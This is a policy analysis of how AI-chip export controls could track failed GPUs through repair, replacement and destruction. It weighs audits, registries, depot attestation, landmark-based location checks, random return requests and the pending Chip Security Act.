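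Auditors can save work by sampling the racks, but they should check every return. If an auditor picks 50 of the 1,005 serial numbers at random and asks to see those GPUs, the chance of picking either of the two missing units is about 10%. Checking all 40 return records would find both. Sampling works much better against large diversions: if 100 GPUs were gone, a sample of 50 would miss all of them only about once in 200 attempts. An operator that knows the date of the count could also borrow GPUs from another of its sites, so the auditor should count both sites on the same day or arrive unannounced.

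### Repair records and the gunsmith's book

Without waiting for Congress, BIS could start by extending the special repair records in paragraph (c) of License Exception RPL to AI chips and adding the serial numbers of both units. Exporters would keep the records at little cost, since they already have to know what they shipped and to whom. According to eCFR, BIS officials may ask for these records at any time, and some RPL shipments of military items also go into annual or semi-annual reports. A yearly report for AI chips could consist of the balance above.

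The weakness is that a supplier would not have to keep the record if it sent a replacement under an ordinary license or under the exemption for US-headquartered companies, because it would not be using RPL. To cover those shipments, BIS would have to write the same duty into licenses and into the reports that exempt companies already have to send it.

RPL's rules are stricter for foreign guns sent to the United States for repair. The importer must list serial numbers on entry and exit, and must also give customs officers the repairer's name, address and contact details. The gun may stay for one year or for as long as the repair takes, whichever is shorter. A similar limit for failed GPUs would replace the undefined word "promptly" with a deadline.

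US federal firearms regulations apply a similar idea to domestic gun repairs. A licensed gunsmith who keeps a customer's gun overnight must enter the maker, model, serial number, date and owner in a record book, and later add when and to whom the gun was returned. The owner does not have to repeat the purchase paperwork to collect the repaired gun or a replacement of the same kind. Federal officers can inspect the book, and license holders have 24 hours to answer a request to trace a gun.

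The gun rules suit chips in two ways. They let a small independent workshop do repairs without the manufacturer's permission, as long as it keeps the required records. They also work without a national register of gun owners, which Congress has forbidden, because investigators trace a gun by asking the maker, then the wholesaler, then the dealer. But removing a gun's serial number is itself a crime, and there seems to be no equivalent offence for peeling the label off an H100. The system also relies on gunsmiths to keep honest records, and inspectors rarely visit.

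### A registry that follows repairs

A chip registry would make tracing quicker because an investigator could look up a chip's last holder directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a registry that covers each advanced chip from fabrication to destruction. Makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip. That rule would give an operator a strong reason to get a receipt from the depot. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes a global registry in a plan for halting very large AI training runs, but that plan would need many more governments to cooperate than export enforcement does.

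Belfield suggests that reports from only six companies would be enough to start a registry: Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Those reports might cover most first sales, but they would leave out the server builders, which handle most returns, so the registry would go out of date as chips were repaired.

If nobody updated a registry for three years, it would list the wrong GPU for about 1.3% of positions at Delta's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, or 14% if operators replaced 5% a year. At the higher rate, an inspector would find at least one mismatch in almost every pair of neighboring eight-GPU servers, and nearly all the mismatches would be innocent.

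An ordinary database can handle the volume of updates. A million GPUs with a 5% replacement rate would produce 50,000 returns a year, or about 820 entries a day at six entries per return. Getting accurate entries from foreign resellers and repairers is harder. Avellar and Grunewald, who want BIS to run the registry, concede that covering reexports would take more cooperation than some countries may offer. A last-holder rule also does little if the last holder is a shell company that has since closed.

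### Checks at the depot and proof of destruction

The depot is the best place to check a returned GPU's identity, because it already has a compatible server and has to test the unit anyway. Staff would request an attestation and compare its key with the one the operator recorded before removal. The builder or Nvidia would run the check, which should add only minutes to each test.

A dead GPU cannot complete this test, so suppliers could require more evidence for any GPU reported as completely dead, such as error logs from the days before the failure. They could also ask operators to attest every GPU once a week so that a recent result is always on file.

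Some dead units will never reach a depot, because shipping costs too much or the customer refuses to give them up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists verifying the decommissioning of obsolete AI chips among the "wicked problems" of compute security, its term for open-ended problems that purely technical fixes do not solve. A photograph of a crushed circuit board is poor proof, since somebody could have removed the processor first. Better evidence would be a continuous video that shows the label, the package still soldered to the board, and then a drill going through the die. A recycler could do this for a modest fee. The owner would lose the processor's salvage value but could still sell the heat sink and, under a lenient rule, the board.

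Even a video may show the wrong die. The supplier could discourage fraud by asking the operator to return one in ten of the units whole, chosen only after the operator had reported them dead. An operator that reported 22 working GPUs as dead would then have about a 90% chance of having to return at least one of them. With three false reports, the chance would be only 27%.

Certificates can be forged, as has happened in aviation. When an approved workshop repairs an aircraft part, it issues a release certificate that gives the part number, any serial number, the work done and an authorized signature. Airlines and maintenance firms rely on this certificate when they buy the part, often from a dealer several sales later. AOG Technics, a small British dealer, sold thousands of engine parts with forged certificates, and the parts ended up in more than a hundred engines. The fraud emerged in 2023,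 after the maintenance arm of the Portuguese airline TAP doubted the paperwork for one part and asked the engine maker Safran, which had not issued it. The dealer's director later pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading.

The forged certificates looked convincing for years, until someone asked the supposed issuer about them. Issuers should therefore record certificates for repaired or destroyed GPUs in a database that the next holder must check, instead of relying on a document shipped with the hardware.

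### A location check before warranty service

A supplier could also check where a customer's GPUs are before it ships a replacement. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, would send the GPU an attestation challenge and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the GPU is near the server, but a slow reply may be due to network delays rather than distance.

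Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each millisecond of allowance in the time limit lets a GPU be about 100 km of fiber farther away without being detected. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a GPU in Shenzhen would reply at least 25 milliseconds late to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur. A fairly crude check could detect that delay if normal replies varied by only a few milliseconds. In the team's simulation of an ordinary 5G mobile connection, normal replies varied by 39 milliseconds, enough to conceal the delay. Reply times over a data center's wired connection should vary less.

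The maker would run the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. The method has known weaknesses, including private high-speed fiber that uses up the allowance and landmarks that an attacker has taken over.

A GPU that needs repair may be too broken to reply to the supplier's challenge. The supplier could challenge the other seven GPUs in the server instead. Their replies would show that the server was in Malaysia, but the eighth GPU could still be anywhere. The check is therefore better at stopping support for a whole smuggled server than at finding one missing GPU. A second check, a week after delivery, could confirm that the replacement was running at the declared site.

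Nvidia is developing software of this kind. According to Avellar and Grunewald, it estimates a GPU's location from the delay in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs, and is due to appear first on Blackwell chips. That would leave out most of the A100s and H100s now reaching the age for repair. The software appears to be part of Fleet Intelligence, an opt-in service mentioned in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator installs the reporting program and can disable or remove it. None of these accounts describes what the software does when an operator replaces a GPU. If both units report to Nvidia, the company could presumably see one GPU stop reporting and another start in the same server, but the GPU that stopped could be broken, switched off or being shipped to China.

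Rajaraman and colleagues' own proposal would be harder to switch off. They would put a 5G radio inside the GPU's package and let the GPU compute only while it held a short-lived permit, which it would get by passing regular location checks at an approved site. A repair depot would need to be an approved site with its own 5G cell, or its staff could not test the GPU at full load. The design so far exists only in simulation, and it could not be added to GPUs already in use. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which also needs new silicon, would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely.

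### Random return requests

Avellar and Grunewald propose a check that would need no new hardware and no on-site inspector. BIS or an auditor would draw serial numbers at random from the registry and tell each owner to send in the matching GPU. The owner would have a short time, for example 24 to 48 hours, to ship it to the nearest US embassy, consulate or US Commercial Service office, using an established courier such as DHL or FedEx so that the courier's records showed where the parcel started. Staff there would check the serial number and other identifiers against the records and send the GPU back. A late or missing parcel, or signs of tampering, would lead to an investigation or inspection.

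At Delta's replacement rate, data centers would already swap about nine GPUs a year for every 2,000 they run, and the requests are expected to add only a small fraction to that number. BIS could also lend the owner a GPU from a reserve while the selected one is away.

How much this adds to ordinary swaps depends on how many GPUs BIS requests. At Delta's rate, a fleet of 1,000 has four or five swaps a year, so ten requests would triple the number. Requesting fewer would make the check much weaker. If an operator had diverted 20% of its GPUs, ten requests would have an 89% chance of including at least one missing unit, compared with 20% for a single request. If it had diverted 2%, even ten requests would find nothing four times out of five. Still, ten extra swaps a year is a light burden for a company with 1,000 GPUs, whatever its ordinary repair rate.

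A smuggler with cooperative partners might still meet the deadline, because a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours and one GPU might be back in two days. Doing this repeatedly would be expensive and risky, since each GPU would have to be pulled out of a running server and taken through customs in both countries.

Repair also gives operators an obvious excuse for a missing GPU, since they can say it failed last week and is on its way to a depot. BIS could check this by looking up the return number if good return records existed, and could otherwise at least judge how plausible the answer was. If 20% of a fleet needed repair each year, the low end of what Reuters' sources suggest, and each unit were away for 30 days, about one GPU in 61 would be away at any time. The chance that two or more of ten randomly chosen GPUs were away would then be about 1%, and practically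 zero at Delta's rate.

Staff at the posts would need secure storage and training, since an owner could put the requested serial number on another GPU or send a replica. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They judge the method to be highly effective, but nobody has tried it on AI chips. An embassy is also unlikely to have a server that can run an H100 module, so its staff could read the label but not request an attestation. It might be better to send the GPUs to a server builder's repair depot, with an official or auditor present, since the depot has the equipment and its staff already know how to receive, test and return them.

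### Auditors and suspicious claims

BIS could accredit private auditors to do most of the counting, though no accreditation scheme exists yet. The auditor would compare the operator's list with the builder's return file and the depot's receipts, then visit the site to see a sample of GPUs. Comparing records for the 40 returns in the example would take ten hours at 15 minutes each, so the visit would probably account for most of the bill, which the operator or exporter would pay.

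An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it, so BIS might do better to assign auditors itself. Auditors can also be deceived. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check people's credentials against a list the company sends in advance. They rate document checks alone as low in effectiveness, because even a moderately resourced smuggler can forge papers.

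Suppliers' support desks are well placed to notice the patterns described earlier, such as a claim from the wrong country or two claims for one serial number. BIS guidance already requires exporters to look into warning signs and forbids them to "self-blind" by avoiding information. A duty to report would go further. The original 2025 text of the Chip Security Act, published by the House Select Committee on China, would have required companies with an export authorization to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

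Read literally, that wording would have made ordinary warranty returns reportable, because a repair depot is not the location in the license application. BIS could have received thousands of reports about legitimate repairs. A more practical rule would require a report only when a claim did not match the sales record and the customer had not explained the mismatch within, say, ten working days. This would cost suppliers little. Its main weakness is that experienced smugglers would stop making claims, although their chips would then lose whatever support they had been getting.

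### What the Chip Security Act would change

Congress may soon settle part of this through the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for verifying that nobody has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. In June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga of Michigan, proposed adding a version to the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to put three export control measures aimed at China into that bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The chip provisions were still under negotiation on 18 November,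 when Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

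Huizenga's June 2026 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits, location checks using landmark servers, and attestations by a reliable company that it can account for all its chips. These attestations are statements signed by people, not cryptographic proofs. Commerce would have a year to issue the final rule.

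Chip repair appears once, in the conditions for company attestations. A US-headquartered company has to certify that it keeps secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. The text qualifies "repair" with the words "to the extent such repair is conducted by or under the direct supervision of" that company or its subsidiaries. Commerce would have to decide whether this means that the company need not certify control over repairs by anyone else, such as a Taiwanese server builder's depot, or that only repairs under the company's supervision are acceptable.

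The text does not mention replacement units or warranty returns, and some of its other provisions would fit them badly:

- Commerce may keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and may demand information from companies involved in design, manufacture, sale, distribution and several other activities. Repair is not on the list.
- The requirements do not apply to chips in the United States. A GPU that goes from Malaysia to a depot in Texas would leave the system on arrival and reenter it only when somebody exported it again.
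- The final rule may require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden place. A dead GPU cannot answer a location check, so every one could trigger a report. The text allows reasonable time to repair the mechanism, but does not say what happens if the chip itself is beyond repair.

The bill has also become weaker on reporting. The March version that Rehman quotes required the final rule to include a reporting duty, while the June text only permits one. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the location record is optional and that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. The plain wording supports both objections, and both matter for returns. Without the record, nobody could draw up a balance for a whole country, and an operator that knew the date of an audit could falsely report missing GPUs as away for repair that week.

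Commerce could fix most of this in its regulations. It would need to make "failed" a separate status for chips, require the serial number of the replacement, and include repairers among the companies that must supply information.

### Objections

**BIS does not have the staff to read every record.** The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close the gap. CBO (2026), Congress's budget office, estimates that the Chip Security Act would create work for ten more employees and cost BIS $12 million between 2026 and 2031. If software matched the 50,000 returns a year from a million GPUs and 1% did not reconcile, ten employees would each have 50 cases a year, or about one a week. They could handle that if auditors asked the first round of questions, but not if mistyped serial numbers left 10% of returns unmatched.

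**The records would expose customers' secrets.** A list of returns shows where a company's data centers are, how many GPUs it has and how often they break. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know this. Suppliers may not want anyone to compare their failure rates. The gunsmith model reduces the risk, because each company keeps its own book and shows an investigator only the entry in question. An auditor could also give BIS only the final balance and the serial numbers of missing units, and keep the rest confidential. Some countries restrict the transfer of data abroad, and the June text would require Commerce to propose how its rules would work in those countries.

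Independent repairers would lose business if BIS accepted only repairs done by the maker or under its supervision, as one reading of the June text suggests. Owners outside China would pay more for repairs, and some would sell failed GPUs as scrap instead, which would send more GPUs into an untracked trade. Open registration would avoid this by letting any workshop outside the embargoed countries register without Nvidia's approval, provided it recorded the serial numbers and keys of the units it handled and accepted occasional inspections. The registry's rules would also have to allow die transplants as legitimate repairs, or an honest workshop's work would look like tampering.

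Record-keeping would still cost a small workshop more per repair than it costs Dell. But an H100 repair brings in over $1,000 even at Shenzhen prices, so the workshop should be able to afford 15 minutes of paperwork.

Workshops in China would not take part, because they have no reason to and US officials cannot make them. The measures would have to work before a chip reaches those workshops. If a GPU left a Malaysian data center as scrap and ended up at a workshop in Shenzhen, the Malaysian operator's balance would still show a missing unit, whatever the workshop recorded. The balance would not help with the hundreds of thousands of chips that are probably in China already, or with future chips that a front company buys and ships onward before anyone counts them at a declared site.

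Owners of chips that enter China lawfully have more reason to comply, because they could lose the right to buy more. BIS already sets conditions for the Chinese buyers of licensed H200s. It could also require a return record and a yearly balance, and refuse further licenses to a buyer whose failed units had disappeared.
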